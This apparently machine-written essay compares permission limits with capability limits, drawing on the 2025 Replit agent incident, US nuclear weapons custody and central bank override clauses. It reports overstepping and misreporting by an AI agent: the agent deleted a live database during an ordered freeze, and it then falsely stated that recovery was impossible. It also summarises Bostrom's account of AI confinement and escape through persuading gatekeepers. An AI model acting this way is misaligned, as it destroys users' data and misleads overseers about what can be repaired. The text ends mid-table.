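# Permission limits and capability limits on AI: which are easier to undo

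## What permission limits and capability limits are

When people and institutions give work to a delegate, they usually limit what it may do. The delegate can be an employee, an army, a central bank or an AI system, and the party whose instructions it is supposed to follow is called the principal. A permission limit is a rule against doing something the delegate is able to do. A capability limit is a lack of the knowledge, skill, tool or part the delegate would need to do it.

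Suppose a company wants a coding agent, an AI system that writes and runs software at a user's request, to build an application. The company keeps its customers' records in a live database, the one the published application runs on. It can tell the agent not to touch that database, or it can never give the agent the password. An agent that has only been told not to touch the database is still able to delete every record, while an agent without the password couldn't delete them even if ordered to.

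### The Replit deletion of July 2025

Jason Lemkin encountered the difference between permission limits and capability limits in July 2025. Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, which runs an online community and events for software entrepreneurs, was building an application with Replit's AI agent. Replit's customers make software by describing it in plain English. After nine days, the agent deleted the live database. According to SaaStr, the database held 1,206 records of executives and at least 1,196 company profiles.

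Lemkin had ordered a code freeze, a period when nobody changes the system. On Replit at that time, a freeze was only an instruction typed to the agent. SaaStr writes that the platform's design made a true freeze impossible to enforce, and that the agent had direct access to live data because Replit then used a single database for both testing and real customers. The SaaStr team had not realised this. *Authorization you build*, a set of lecture slides from a UT Austin course, notes that the agent still had working credentials during the freeze.

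The accounts agree on that outline but differ on some details. SaaStr links Lemkin's eleven warnings in capital letters to unauthorised code changes, while The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025) links them to invented data, including a 4,000-record database of fictional people. The Stack adds that Lemkin did not post his exact prompts or the full sequence of events, so outsiders cannot tell how clear the order was. Whether or not it was clear, an agent without access to the live records could not have deleted them. According to lifeof_jer's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, a different coding agent deleted another company's live database and backups in nine seconds in 2026, despite written safety rules.

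Lemkin got his data back. Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, said that such a deletion "should never be possible" (Nolan, 2025, *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company's database*). Replit's main remedy was to restrict the agent's access rather than give it a sterner instruction. The company began giving each application separate development and production databases and, by default, kept the agent to the development one. Replit now states in its documentation that the agent "is not able to modify the production database", though it can read a copy of the live data.

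The agent can still affect the live records in one way. When a user publishes a new version, changes to the structure of the development database, including deleted tables, carry over to the live one. The publishing tool flags changes that could destroy data and waits for the user's approval, so at that point the capability limit depends on the user reading the warning.

### What enforces a limit, and what it costs to lift

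Lemkin could have lifted the freeze with a sentence, but he had not, and the database disappeared anyway. The incident therefore helps show what enforces a limit, but it is hardly evidence of how hard a limit is to undo. People often confuse these two questions because they assume a limit that depends on obedience must be easy to remove, and one that depends on the AI lacking the means must be hard to remove.

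The answer to the first question is either that the delegate complies or that it lacks the means. The answer to the second is the lifting cost, which is the time, money and consent that a specified party needs to undo the limit.

The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, often many billions of them. Training adjusts them until the model's output fits the examples. They are stored in files, and anyone with a copy can run the model on their own machines, outside the developer's accounts and contracts, and can train it further. Some developers publish their weights, and others keep them private.

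Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model on a smaller set of data. Developers use it, among other things, to make a model refuse harmful requests. They train it on harmful requests paired with refusals until it refuses similar requests as well. The knowledge needed to answer those requests can remain in the weights. Fine-tuning the model on examples of complying with such requests can weaken the refusals, and it takes far less data and computing than the original training did.

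A classifier is a smaller AI system that checks requests to the main model and its answers, and blocks those it scores as harmful. The developer can switch it off, or relax it for one customer, without changing the main model's weights, and someone who runs a copied model need not run the classifier. Classifiers and trained refusals are both safeguards, which are measures placed on or around a capable model to stop it from giving certain help.

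Limits that work through compliance can be easy or hard to undo, and so can limits that work through lack of means. An instruction to leave the database alone works through compliance, and a second instruction cancels it. A trained refusal also works through compliance, but no single authorised sentence removes it, so the developer has to train the model again. A withheld password works through lack of means, and its owner can type it in within seconds. A subject that the model never learned is also a lack of means, but to undo that limit someone has to gather the missing material and train the model on it. Developers can leave a subject out by removing it from the training data (data filtering), or try to take it out of the model afterwards (unlearning).

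### The cost to whom

How easy a limit is to undo depends on who is trying to undo it. The password's owner can enter it in a few seconds. A thief who has copied the model's weights cannot get the password from them, because the weights do not contain it. A trained refusal is easier to undo for the thief, who can fine-tune it away, than for an ordinary user, who has no setting to change.

| Limit | What enforces it | Cost for the user | Cost for the developer | Cost for someone who has the weights |
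|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Compliance | One sentence, if the user gave the instruction | One line in the standing instructions | One sentence |
| Trained refusal | Compliance | No setting to change; a reworded request may get past it | A fine-tuning run | A fine-tuning run, with nobody's consent |
| Withheld password | Lack of means | Seconds, if the user owns the database | A change to the product, if the developer also hosts the database | Out of reach without the database owner |
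| Untaught subject | Lack of means | Some help from pasted documents | New data and further training | New data and further training |

A business customer that builds a product on a developer's model can lift its own standing instructions to the model at will, but it needs the developer's consent to relax a classifier. A government may have more money than any of the other parties and still lack the model's weights. It then mainly needs the developer's consent, which it has to get by persuasion, payment or legal compulsion. Some principals hold an override, a formal power to set aside a limit or a delegate's decision. An override makes a limit easier to lift only for its holder, or for someone who successfully poses as the holder.

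Replit redesigned its product to keep its agent from changing an application's live database, but the application's owner may be able to undo that limit with one message. The owner can open the database, switch on editing and change the records by hand, which the agent cannot do. The database's connection settings include its password, and Replit warns users not to paste them into a chat. An owner who does so anyway may give the agent access, unless Replit blocks the connection in some other way.

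Limits also differ in how much an agent can do each time someone lifts them. Telling an agent that the freeze is over lets it change anything until someone says otherwise. The UT Austin slides recommend a much narrower approval for dangerous actions. The agent prepares one exact change and a person approves it, but the approval expires after fifteen minutes or as soon as any detail differs. A mistaken approval then allows only one action, but someone has to be available to approve each one.

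### Capability control and motivation selection

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, drew a related distinction for AI systems far more capable than people. He begins with what economists call the principal–agent problem, in which someone who appoints another to act for them has to worry about whether the other will do so faithfully. When both parties are human, managers can use tools such as background checks and independent auditors. He argues that a superintelligent machine requires new methods, which must be in place before the system becomes superintelligent.

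Bostrom sorts the methods into capability control, which limits what the system can do, and motivation selection, which shapes what it wants to do. Capability control includes boxing (confining the system and its channels to the outside world), incentives, stunting (restricting its faculties or its information) and tripwires that detect a breach and react to it. These categories only partly match permission and capability limits. Boxing and stunting are capability limits, but incentives leave the ability intact and make its use unattractive. A permission limit relies on motivation selection, because a rule alone restrains only a system that is disposed to follow rules.

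Bostrom treats capability control as a supplement. He grants that physical confinement is easy to apply, combines with most other methods, and is unlikely to cause a catastrophe that would not have happened anyway. But he worries that builders will overlook routes out. A machine with no arms and no network connection might still generate radio waves through the activity of its own circuits, and even if builders block these with a metal screen, there may be other routes nobody has thought of. He also worries that the system could persuade or trick a gatekeeper into letting it out, since he does not regard human beings as secure systems.

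Confinement also makes a system less useful. A completely isolated system would affect nothing and so be of little use, while every channel that makes it useful is also a possible way out. *Superintelligence 13*, a post written for a reading group on the book, describes the same difficulty with stunting, since it is hard to limit a system enough to make it safe and still have something worth using. The post adds its own objection that someone less careful may build an unconstrained system that overtakes one under capability control. Bostrom also fears a false sense of security and wants builders to regard confinement as "icing on the cake".

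Bostrom distrusts observed obedience even more, so none of this is a defence of permission limits. A system able to plan could behave well while it is weak and stop when it no longer needs to, so a long record of compliance would prove little.

Bostrom's argument, however, concerns a delegate that tries to lift its own limit, and it assumes that the delegate is better at persuasion and planning than its guards. The Replit agent was not such a delegate. It used access it already had, and nothing in the accounts suggests that it escaped confinement. Withholding that access would very probably have saved the records. For delegates of this sort, a capability limit can be the main protection. Bostrom's ranking becomes more relevant as systems get better at escaping confinement and persuading people.

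### The claim under test

One instruction lifts a prohibition, even if the instruction is mistaken, coerced or forged. Restoring a missing ability can take time, data and money, but it can also take seconds, as when someone hands over a password. Capability limits are therefore not always harder to undo than permission limits. For the same action and the same party, though, taking away the means may create a limit that is harder to lift than a rule. A limit that is harder to lift is not necessarily better, because one that nobody can lift will also stand in the way when circumstances change.

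Emergencies are one of three pressures that test limits in practice. In an emergency, keeping the limit looks more dangerous than lifting it, and the principal wants to lift it immediately. If Lemkin's application had broken down at night with customers waiting, he might have had good reason to let the agent repair the live database, and he could have lifted a rule faster than he could have given the agent a password it lacked. But a false alarm feels the same as a real emergency to the person who has to decide.

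Commercial incentives also weaken permission limits, more slowly and without a crisis. According to The Register, Lemkin ran up $607.70 in charges beyond his monthly plan within three and a half days, and he said he did not mind. He was delighted that he could go from an idea to a published application without interruption. Each barrier between the agent and the live system takes away some of what he was paying for. Similarly, Bostrom expects that AI projects with tight budgets, or in a close race, may skimp on safeguards that slow them down.

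Manipulation works by changing what the principal or the delegate believes. An outsider can forge an instruction or persuade the real principal to give one, and a delegate's own reports can mislead the person who relies on them. After the deletion, Replit's agent generated messages stating that recovery was impossible. Lemkin believed them at first, but the restore function worked when he tried it. He later told Nolan that, given what he had since learned, he would have challenged the agent's statement. False reports matter even when no one intends to deceive, because a principal who relies on them can mistakenly lift a limit or give up on a remedy.

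## American nuclear weapons, 1946 to 1962: withheld parts, orders and locks

For several years after the Second World War, the United States kept a capability limit on its armed forces. The president was the principal and the military was the delegate. A civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, held the country's atomic bombs, so the Air Force could not drop one until the Commission handed it over. During the 1950s two presidents moved most of the bombs to the military, and one of them gave senior commanders advance permission to use them in certain emergencies. In 1962 President John F. Kennedy returned to a physical limit by ordering coded locks for the weapons in Europe.

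### A bomb in two parts

Congress created the Atomic Energy Commission through the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, after rejecting a bill that would have let serving military officers sit on its board and run it day to day. The five commissioners and their general manager were all civilians. According to *History of the Custody and Deployment of Nuclear Weapons* (1978), a formerly top-secret study by the Office of the Assistant to the Secretary of Defense (Atomic Energy), one aim was to put such a powerful weapon in the hands of civilians who answered directly to the president. Supporters of the Act also expected scientists to cooperate more readily with a civilian body.

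The Act gave the president a way to undo the arrangement. Section 6 let him direct the Commission to deliver weapons or nuclear material to the armed forces whenever he thought national defence required it. He did not need a vote in Congress or the Commission's agreement.

The bombs of that period had two separable parts. The larger, which the Pentagon called the non-nuclear assembly, was the casing with its high explosives and electrical gear. The other was the core, a capsule of uranium or plutonium that a crew could insert shortly before use. An assembly could not produce a nuclear explosion without its capsule, so the government could send assemblies abroad and keep the capsules at home. Similarly, some AI researchers now try to confine a model's dangerous knowledge to a removable part.

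At first the Commission held both parts, and the military lacked the skill to use them anyway. When President Truman received a briefing in April 1947, the country had about 13 bombs, all unassembled, and no team competent to assemble one. The services began training teams, and by 1950 military personnel were doing most of the work at the Commission's storage sites. Site Baker, for example, had eleven Commission employees and about 500 military personnel, about 200 of them guards.

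A bomber crew in England still had no bomb, but at Site Baker the Commission relied heavily on the obedience of the organisation it was supposed to keep the bombs from. In 1951 at least one commissioner thought the Commission's custody of the bombs was "an empty concept".

### Truman's refusal in 1948

The military wanted to hold the bombs itself. General Lewis Brereton, who chaired the committee linking the services to the Commission, wrote in November 1947 that forces needed "actual custody" of complete weapons to be ready at all times. Norris Bradbury, the director of the Los Alamos laboratory, thought the bombs were too complicated for the military to maintain. In spring 1948, General Kenneth Nichols argued for the services that men who might have to use the weapon in battle needed to have handled and repaired it. He also wanted a single line of command from the president to the fighting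 units, because confusion could leave a task with "two masters" undone.

On 24 June 1948 the Soviet Union blockaded Berlin. Truman sent B-29 bombers to England and West Germany, but the bombs stayed in the United States. On 21 July James Forrestal, the Secretary of Defense, asked Truman to order the transfer. All three services and the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's senior military officers, backed the request.

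Truman refused, and three days later he said publicly that custody of atomic weapons was "the proper function of the civil authorities". His formal reply cited public policy, the close link between custody and weapons research, the efficiency of the existing arrangements and the general world situation. He had also told Forrestal that he might reconsider after the autumn elections.

The limit held in this emergency because the one person who could lift it with a signature declined to, and Forrestal could not get around him. The Commission kept the bombs. After the refusal, the Defense Department concentrated on making a handover faster. With the Commission's help, it rehearsed and revised its plans for an emergency transfer.

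### Korea and the first cores

War broke out in Korea in June 1950, and the Joint Chiefs worried that American forces in Europe were unprepared too, so that summer they asked to store non-nuclear assemblies in Britain. They also asked because transport aircraft were scarce, and with the heavy assemblies already in place, only the capsules would have to be flown. Truman agreed the day after the Commission did, and twenty days later he approved more assemblies for Guam and an aircraft carrier. By September a carrier in the Mediterranean had eleven assemblies aboard, but the Commission kept the capsules in the United States.

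The first cores followed in the spring of 1951, during the war. Gordon Dean, by then the Commission's chairman, telephoned the White House after learning that the Joint Chiefs had asked for a small number of them. Truman had already decided to approve the request when he met Dean on 6 April. Dean left with the impression that the Commission would at least have a say before anyone used the weapons. Truman made General Hoyt Vandenberg, the Air Force chief of staff, his personal representative for custody, and the weapons went to Guam in late June.

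The military had no lawful way to obtain the cores without the president. The services had pressed for custody since 1946 and were refused even in 1948, when the Berlin blockade strengthened their case. The president could hand the cores over by issuing a directive, which the Commission could not veto. Keeping the cores out of military custody therefore protected the country against a general acting alone, but gave it much less protection against a president who changed his mind.

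At about the same time, the Joint Chiefs themselves rejected as "untimely" a proposal to send enough cores overseas to match the assemblies already there. By late 1952 they were calling such a deployment essential.

### Eisenhower spreads the stockpile

In September 1952 Truman approved a plan under which the Defense Department would hold all the weapons overseas and as many at home as it needed for readiness, and the Commission would keep the rest. President Eisenhower carried it out on a large scale. On 20 June 1953 he let the military have cores to match the assemblies on its carriers and at bases where no other government's consent was needed. On 1 December 1954 he approved a general dispersal to bases at home and abroad.

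These steps came mainly from rivalry with the Soviet Union, which had tested its own bomb in August 1949, rather than from any single crisis. American commanders planned to use a large share of their weapons in the first few days of a war, and the Joint Chiefs wanted those weapons within reach. They also argued that a scattered stockpile was less vulnerable to attack. The stockpile grew from 438 weapons in 1951 to 2,280 in 1955 and 12,305 in 1959, and several thousand bombs were harder for a small civilian agency to look after than a few dozen.

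Eisenhower made one exception in August 1955, when he kept weapons of more than 600 kilotons, about forty times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, in the Commission's custody even at military bases and on ships. Small groups of civilian custodians kept the capsules in compartments that the Commission controlled. Under the agreed rules, nobody could insert a capsule unless a custodian approved and was present.

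By February 1956 the Joint Chiefs were complaining that crews who had loaded a bomb before the president approved its transfer had to unload it to install the capsule, and that capsules needed a civilian escort on supply flights. Charles Wilson, the Secretary of Defense, worried that even a well-disguised civilian on a warship might reveal to an enemy what the ship carried. He proposed that military commanders act as the Commission's custodians, since they would be "equally amenable to orders".

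The Commission accepted this arrangement for ships in June 1956, and in February 1957 Eisenhower extended it to every base that held these weapons. A ship's captain was now both the Commission's custodian and the person its custody was meant to restrain. The Commission formally kept custody, but an instruction had replaced a missing part, mostly for convenience.

In February 1959 Eisenhower dropped the exception and ordered the Commission to transfer all the dispersed weapons, which put about four-fifths of the stockpile in military hands. In 1966 the Commission itself proposed giving up the last weapons it held, 1,800 at most, because the change would eliminate 36 posts and save $293,000 a year. It signed the agreement in 1967.

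By then the separate core was disappearing as well. Newer "sealed-pit" weapons had their nuclear material permanently built in, which suited forces that had to react within minutes but left no capsule to lock away. Custodians could still withhold the arming plug, a small part without which the weapon could not detonate. For Nike Hercules anti-aircraft missiles, they also kept the motor igniters and controlled the firing console. Removing a part from the Thor and Jupiter ballistic missiles would have slowed the launch too much, so control depended on a launch panel with two keys, one for an American officer and one for an allied officer.

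### Permission in advance

A commander with a complete bomb still needed the president's order to use it. Eisenhower relaxed this permission limit too in April 1956, when he gave advance authority to use nuclear weapons in the air defence of the United States. After a practice alert in June 1955 exposed potentially serious delays, he also approved an automatic transfer of every finished weapon still with the Commission. The transfer would begin as soon as one of several senior commanders declared a defence emergency, without waiting for the president. In March 1960 the government tightened the rule so that only the Joint Chiefs or a higher authority could order the transfer, with a code word to prove that the order was genuine.

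Eisenhower later authorised use beyond air defence. The National Security Council's 1956 *Basic National Security Policy* let only the president decide what to authorise in advance. Eisenhower's guidelines are dated 16 May 1957, and Burr, an analyst at the National Security Archive, a private research institute in Washington, has published them in full. In late 1959 Eisenhower approved instructions for the top commanders, which remained in place during the early 1960s. The National Security Archive (2001), which published the instructions, reported that they also covered the Secretary of Defense.

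The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, SAC* covered what the head of Strategic Air Command, which ran the long-range bombers, could do if a nuclear attack on the United States had occurred and he could not reach the Joint Chiefs. He first had to confirm the attack through procedures the president had approved. Censors have blacked out what he could do next. The parallel *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, Atlantic* required its recipient to comply with agreements with allied governments if he retaliated from their territory, and to warn bomber crews that he might recall them.

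In such a case, rules the president had set earlier would replace a decision by him at the time, and a commander would have to judge during the crisis whether they applied. Few people could question the arrangement, because it was secret. The first documentary evidence came out almost forty years later, in the National Security Archive's *First Documented Evidence That U.S. Presidents Predelegated Nuclear Weapons Release Authority* (1998).

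### The argument from deterrence

There was a serious argument for all this. A nuclear force deters an attack only if the enemy expects it to strike back. If the bombers are in England and their cores are in the United States, an enemy may hope to win before the cores arrive. The president is a similar weak point if only he can give the order, because an enemy who kills him in the first strike may face no reply.

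In the early 1950s, the Joint Chiefs warned that communication failures, transport problems and enemy action would delay weapons stored far from the front. The Office of the Assistant to the Secretary of Defense (Atomic Energy) largely agreed in hindsight. By the 1960s the warheads were on missiles in silos and submarines, and the time for a decision had shrunk from hours to minutes. The office concluded that civilian custody would have seriously weakened deterrence under those conditions.

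The argument is persuasive for missiles that have to launch within minutes. It explains earlier events less well, since in 1951 the Joint Chiefs themselves saw no hurry to send more cores abroad. The delays in the 1955 alert came from authorising the transfer and notifying the people involved, and better procedures might have shortened them without changing who held the bombs. The study also comes from the department that won the custody dispute.

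Which physical limits are workable depends largely on how long the warning is. A day is enough time for an aircraft to bring a core, but with fifteen minutes' warning, a physical limit is workable only if someone can lift it with something as quick as a key or a message.

### Coded locks

By 1960 NATO's supreme commander in Europe, an American general, had authorised certain allied air forces to keep two aircraft per squadron on fifteen minutes' notice with complete American weapons aboard. American custodians stayed with the weapons. The Pentagon considered the weapons to be in American custody as long as an ally would have to use force to take one.

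Members of the congressional Joint Committee on Atomic Energy inspected the arrangements in late 1960 and seriously doubted that they were legal. They also complained that the Defense Department had not told them when it put the aircraft on alert. Chet Holifield, who led the inspection, had already blamed the erosion of civilian control partly on "a gradual step-by-step surrender" to military pressure. His group recommended fitting every nuclear weapon in NATO Europe with a device called a permissive action link.

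After Kennedy took office in January 1961, he and his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, stopped further deliveries of nuclear weapons for allied forces until plans for permissive action links were under way. According to the National Security Archive's *JFK Wondered Whether Control of U.S. Nuclear Weapons Assigned to NATO Allies*, the links were supposed to guard against an ally seizing a weapon and against "a psychotic attempt to fire one".

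Engineers could not yet provide everything the president wanted. OpEdNews' *The U S Nuclear Presence* summarises a July 1961 note in which John Pender, a State Department lawyer, described the options. A mechanical lock could prevent unauthorised use but not premature use. An electronic lock could prevent a premature or unauthorised detonation, but it was years away.

On 6 June 1962, in the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962), Kennedy committed the government to buying suitable devices for all current and future nuclear weapons in NATO commands, for both American and allied forces. The order also required extra money for the Atomic Energy Commission.

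A permissive action link is a device in a nuclear weapon, or in the system that fires it, that prevents arming or launch until someone enters the right code. The earliest ones were little more than locks on the control and firing systems. Some later designs encrypt the weapon's firing settings and need the code to recover them, so bypassing the lock does not produce a proper detonation. Some can also ruin the warhead if someone tampers with it.

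A crew with a locked weapon has the bomb, the aircraft and the training but lacks the code. The lock therefore limits the capability of a thief or a crew that wants to fire without orders, as withholding the core once did. But the holder of the code can send it in a message, while a core had to be flown in. The lock does not stop a president from ordering an attack by mistake.

The links made it easier to disperse weapons while keeping control of them, because a locked weapon can stay near its aircraft. In a single directive in April 1962, Kennedy approved more weapons for allied forces and told the Commission to develop the links. By May 1965 the United States had more than 5,900 nuclear weapons in Western Europe, and the Pentagon planned to add about 1,800 within a year.

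Installation took longer than the order suggested. The National Security Council's *Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL* (1963) gave the work top priority in March 1963, but in June 1965 President Johnson was still ordering the installation of links in Europe at the earliest practicable date. The 1962 order did not cover the Minuteman missiles based in the United States. The Department of Defense's *Permissive link for Minuteman* (1963) shows that officials put off a decision on those missiles in August 1963 to wait for a feasibility report.

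Coded locks also conflict with advance permission to fire. If everyone who knows the code dies in the first attack, a commander with Eisenhower's instructions may be allowed to fire but unable to. Giving him the code beforehand solves that problem, but then the lock no longer restrains him.

Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer, claimed in 2004 that Strategic Air Command had set the codes for its Minuteman locks to eight zeros and kept them that way until 1977. He said crews had to check that the panel showed only zeros. The Air Force denied in 2014 that it had ever used such a code to enable or launch a Minuteman. The claim rests largely on Blair's account, and it does not concern the NATO weapons in Kennedy's order. If he was right, the crews had the code all along, and only their orders kept them from using it.

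## Central banks that a government can overrule at a price

Some governments can overrule their central bank, the institution that sets a country's interest rates, but the law makes this power awkward to use because they must do so publicly and answer for the result. By contrast, an American president could hand atomic bombs to the military with a signature, and Eisenhower's advance permission to use them stayed secret for almost forty years.

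The government is the principal and the central bank is the delegate. The bank is always able to cut interest rates, but its legal duty to keep prices stable forbids it from doing so merely because ministers want a boom. That duty is a permission limit, and the override lets ministers lift it.

Ministers often have a reason to overrule a central bank. Lower interest rates encourage spending and hiring fairly soon, while the inflation arrives later, perhaps after an election. But employers and workers learn to expect this and build higher inflation into wages and prices, so the country ends up with more inflation and no extra jobs. Yuan traces the economic literature on this problem to a 1977 paper by Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott. In *Monetary Policy without Commitment*, Afrouzi, Halac and colleagues calculate that welfare is much lower when a central bank cannot commit itself than when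 it keeps to an inflation target.

### Four override clauses

The clauses that let a government overrule its central bank are in New Zealand's *Reserve Bank of New Zealand Act 1989*, the *Bank of Canada Act* (1985), the United Kingdom's *Bank of England Act 1998* and Australia's *Reserve Bank Act 1959* (current text in Federal Register of Legislation, 2025).

| Clause | Who decides | Condition | What the government must disclose | How long the order lasts |
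|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Zealand, section 12 | Governor-General, on the minister's advice | None | The order, in the official gazette and to Parliament, as soon as practicable | Up to 12 months, renewable repeatedly |
| Canada, section 14 | Minister, with the cabinet's approval | A disagreement that remains after consultation | The directive, in the gazette at once and to Parliament within 15 days if it is sitting | A period stated in the directive |
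| United Kingdom, section 19 | Treasury, after consulting the bank's governor | The public interest and "extreme economic circumstances" | The order, to Parliament | 28 days unless both Houses approve it, and three months at most |
| Australia, section 11 | Governor-General, on the government's advice | A disagreement that the Treasurer and the bank's board cannot settle | The order and a statement from each side, to Parliament within 15 sitting days | No fixed limit |

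In New Zealand the order changes the bank's goal, but the bank still sets the interest rate. The existing inflation targets lapse, and the minister and the bank's governor have thirty days to set new ones. Under the 1989 Act, a minister could also direct the bank by written notice to buy or sell foreign currency, but if the governor thought this would conflict with stable prices, he could refuse until the government made a section 12 order. A minister who wanted to weaken price stability through the exchange rate therefore had to do it openly. The *Reserve Bank of New Zealand Act 2021* keeps both arrangements and allows the House of Representatives to disallow the order.

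Canada's clause grew out of a 1961 dispute between the government and James Coyne, the governor of the Bank of Canada, over his tight monetary policy. The government had no clear legal power to overrule him, so it asked Parliament to declare his post vacant. The Senate rejected the bill, and Coyne resigned. His successor, Louis Rasminsky, took the job on the understanding that the government could direct the bank if it did so publicly, and Parliament wrote that power into law in 1967. The minister must put the directive in writing, "in specific terms" and for a stated period. Similarly, the UT Austin slides recommend that approvals for coding agents be exact and expire.

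The British clause is the only one of the four that requires an emergency, and it has the shortest time limit. The order binds the bank as soon as the Treasury makes it, and Parliament votes afterwards. While in force, it suspends the bank's legal objectives, including price stability, which section 11 of the same Act puts first. The Treasury decides for itself whether circumstances are extreme. In October 2022, when mortgage costs were rising, Tax Research UK's *The government can set interest rates in the situation we are now* (2022) called on the Treasury to step in. The post argued that if millions of households faced mortgage bills they could not afford, it was hard to see what else an economic emergency might be. Someone who wants lower rates can sincerely describe an ordinary, painful rise as an emergency.

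In Australia, the Treasurer can overrule the central bank's board, but the two must first try to agree. If they fail, the board writes a statement of its case. The Treasurer must then tell the board that the government "accepts responsibility" for the policy it imposes, and give Parliament both the board's statement and the government's, which makes the board's objections public.

Using one of these clauses can damage a government politically, because ministers have to put their names to the decision and voters and lenders can hold them accountable for it. A governor who received a directive would probably resign, which would embarrass the government further.

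### Why nobody seems to have used them

No government is known to have used any of the four powers. The Australian Citizens Party (2024), a small party that campaigned to keep Australia's clause, reported that it had gone unused for 72 years. The consequences of using these powers may deter ministers, but there are two other possible explanations.

Central banks may give way before a minister has to issue an order, and governments also have quieter means of influence. In February 2021 New Zealand's government did not use its section 12 override. Instead it changed the bank's remit, its standing instructions, through the *Reserve Bank of New Zealand (Replacement of Remit for Monetary Policy Committee) Order 2021*. The new remit required the committee that sets interest rates to assess how its decisions affected the government's policy of more sustainable house prices, but kept the inflation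 target at 1 to 3 per cent. Governments can also use appointments. Under the arrangements the Bank of England described in 1998, the Chancellor, who heads the Treasury, would choose four of the nine members of its new rate-setting committee. If the formal override is hard to use, ministers may turn to these methods instead.

### Australia's attempt to abolish its override

In November 2023, following an independent review of the Reserve Bank, the Australian government introduced a bill that would have removed its own power to overrule the bank's monetary policy (Parliament of Australia, *Treasury Laws Amendment (Reserve Bank Reforms) Bill 2023*, 2023). According to The Nightly's *Greens and Labor seal 11-hour deal to shake up central bank structure*, the review argued that keeping a special power for the Treasurer would undermine the bank's credibility, because people would doubt that its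 decisions were free of short-run politics.

Both the Greens and the conservative Coalition wanted to keep the clause. In the *Coalition Senators' Dissenting Report*, the Coalition said it supported the bank's independence, which its own government had formalised in 1996. The Greens argued that an elected government should ultimately be responsible for interest rates, and called the clause "an essential democratic safeguard" in a passage that the Australian Citizens Party quotes. They also said it protected mortgage holders and renters from unreasonable rate rises. Using it for that purpose would make the override a tool for ordinary times, which was the concern raised in the review.

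The Coalition withdrew its support for the bill in September 2024 over how the government might fill the new boards, so the government needed the Greens. According to InvestorDaily's *RBA slated for 1 March transformation*, the Greens first asked the Treasurer, Jim Chalmers, for an immediate cut in interest rates. He could hardly have delivered one without overruling the bank, and the government refused, even though its bill was at risk. The Greens dropped the demand and instead got the government to keep section 11, against the review's advice (InDaily, *Reserve Bank dual boards finally get green light*, 2024).

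The final law, the *Treasury Laws Amendment (Reserve Bank Reforms) Act 2024*, left the override intact. It repealed only the first subsection of section 11 and moved that subsection's duty to keep the government informed into a new section. In July 2025, Chalmers issued an updated statement on monetary policy and said the reforms reinforced the bank's independence (Suljanovic, 2025, *Government cements RBA overhaul with new rules*).

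The episode gives both sides some support. The existence of an override led to a demand to use it for an ordinary grievance, but the minister who held the power refused, even though agreeing might have saved his bill.

### The argument for keeping a way out

People who write a limit cannot foresee every situation in which it will apply. A central bank with a strict duty to keep prices stable may do well for decades, until a slump or a war in which following that duty strictly does great harm. An override leaves the judgement in such cases to someone who is there when they happen.

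Australia's clause began with a case of this kind. According to the Australian Citizens Party, the Labor government of John Curtin and Ben Chifley had the Great Depression in mind when it created the power in 1945. During the Depression, the party says, Sir Robert Gibson of the Commonwealth Bank, then the country's central bank, had refused credit to the government of the day. The party plainly sides with that government, but even someone who thinks Gibson was right about credit can accept that the country needed a lawful way to settle the dispute.

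An override power can also protect the central bank. Canada's government had no such power in 1961, and it tried to remove the governor. A written directive on one policy for a fixed period would have been a much smaller intrusion. Abolishing the override would not make a central bank's independence permanent where Parliament can rewrite the law. It would make overruling the bank harder, because the government would have to pass a new Act, but a government desperate enough to do that could change far more than a single interest-rate decision.

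The argument against letting a government overrule its central bank is that doing so weakens the bank's credibility. If people expect the government to interfere, they expect higher inflation, so some of the harm occurs before the government uses the override. The economist Susanne Lohmann worked out how to balance credibility against the flexibility to respond to a crisis.

### Lohmann's model

In Lohmann's *Optimal Commitment in Monetary Policy* (*American Economic Review*, 1992), a government appoints a "conservative" central banker, who dislikes inflation more than the government does. This keeps average inflation down, but the banker does too little to stabilize output after an economic shock. The government therefore keeps the option to dismiss the banker, with a penalty for using it.

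A simple version of the model starts with output:

y = π − πᵉ − ε

Here y is the percentage by which output exceeds its normal level, π is inflation, and πᵉ is the inflation people expected when they agreed their wages and prices. The shock ε averages zero and lowers output when it is positive. Output rises only if inflation is higher than people expected.

The government wants to make its loss, L, as small as possible:

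L = π² + λ(y − k)²

The number k is how far above normal the government wants output to be, and λ (above zero) is the weight it puts on output relative to inflation. Squaring makes large misses count much more than small ones. The banker minimises the same expression with (1 + δ)π² in place of π², where δ is the banker's extra dislike of inflation. Overriding the banker adds c to the government's loss.

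Events happen in this order:

1. The government appoints a banker with a certain δ and fixes c.
2. People form their expectation πᵉ and sign contracts.
3. The shock ε arrives, and both the banker and the government see it.
4. The banker chooses π.
5. The government accepts that choice, or pays c and sets its own preferred rate.

The government's preferred inflation rate is λ(πᵉ + k + ε)/(1 + λ). The banker's has the same numerator but a divisor of 1 + λ + δ, so it is lower whenever πᵉ + k + ε is positive. Overruling the banker reduces the government's loss by (1 + λ) times the square of the gap between the banker's choice and the government's preferred rate, so the government overrules only when this reduction exceeds c.

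The banker knows this. After a small shock, the gap is small and he can safely choose the rate he prefers. After an extreme one, he moves towards the government's preference, just far enough that overruling him is no longer worth c. The threat is enough, so the government never has to use its power. If real central banks behave like this, we should expect decades without a directive, and that record does not prove that the banks ignored what ministers wanted.

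Lohmann concludes that the best c is above zero but finite. If c is zero, the banker has to do whatever the government wants. People foresee this and expect inflation of λk, so average output gains nothing. If c is slightly above zero, the banker can hold inflation a little below the government's preference. The direct loss from doing so depends on the square of the gap, while the fall in expected inflation is proportional to the gap itself, so for a small gap the benefit exceeds the loss.

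If c is so high that the government can never use the override, the banker responds too weakly to every large shock. The benefit of a stronger response grows with the size of the shock. A stronger response also raises expected inflation, but only a little if such shocks are rare. Lowering c until the threat of an override strengthens the banker's response to the most extreme shocks therefore reduces the average loss.

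Suppose, for illustration, that λ = 1, k = 2 and δ = 3. Out of every twenty years, one has a bad shock of 10, one has a good shock of the same size, and eighteen have no shock.

| Override cost | Inflation in a normal year | Inflation after the bad shock | Output after the bad shock | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0% | 7.0% | 5.0% below normal | 13.00 |
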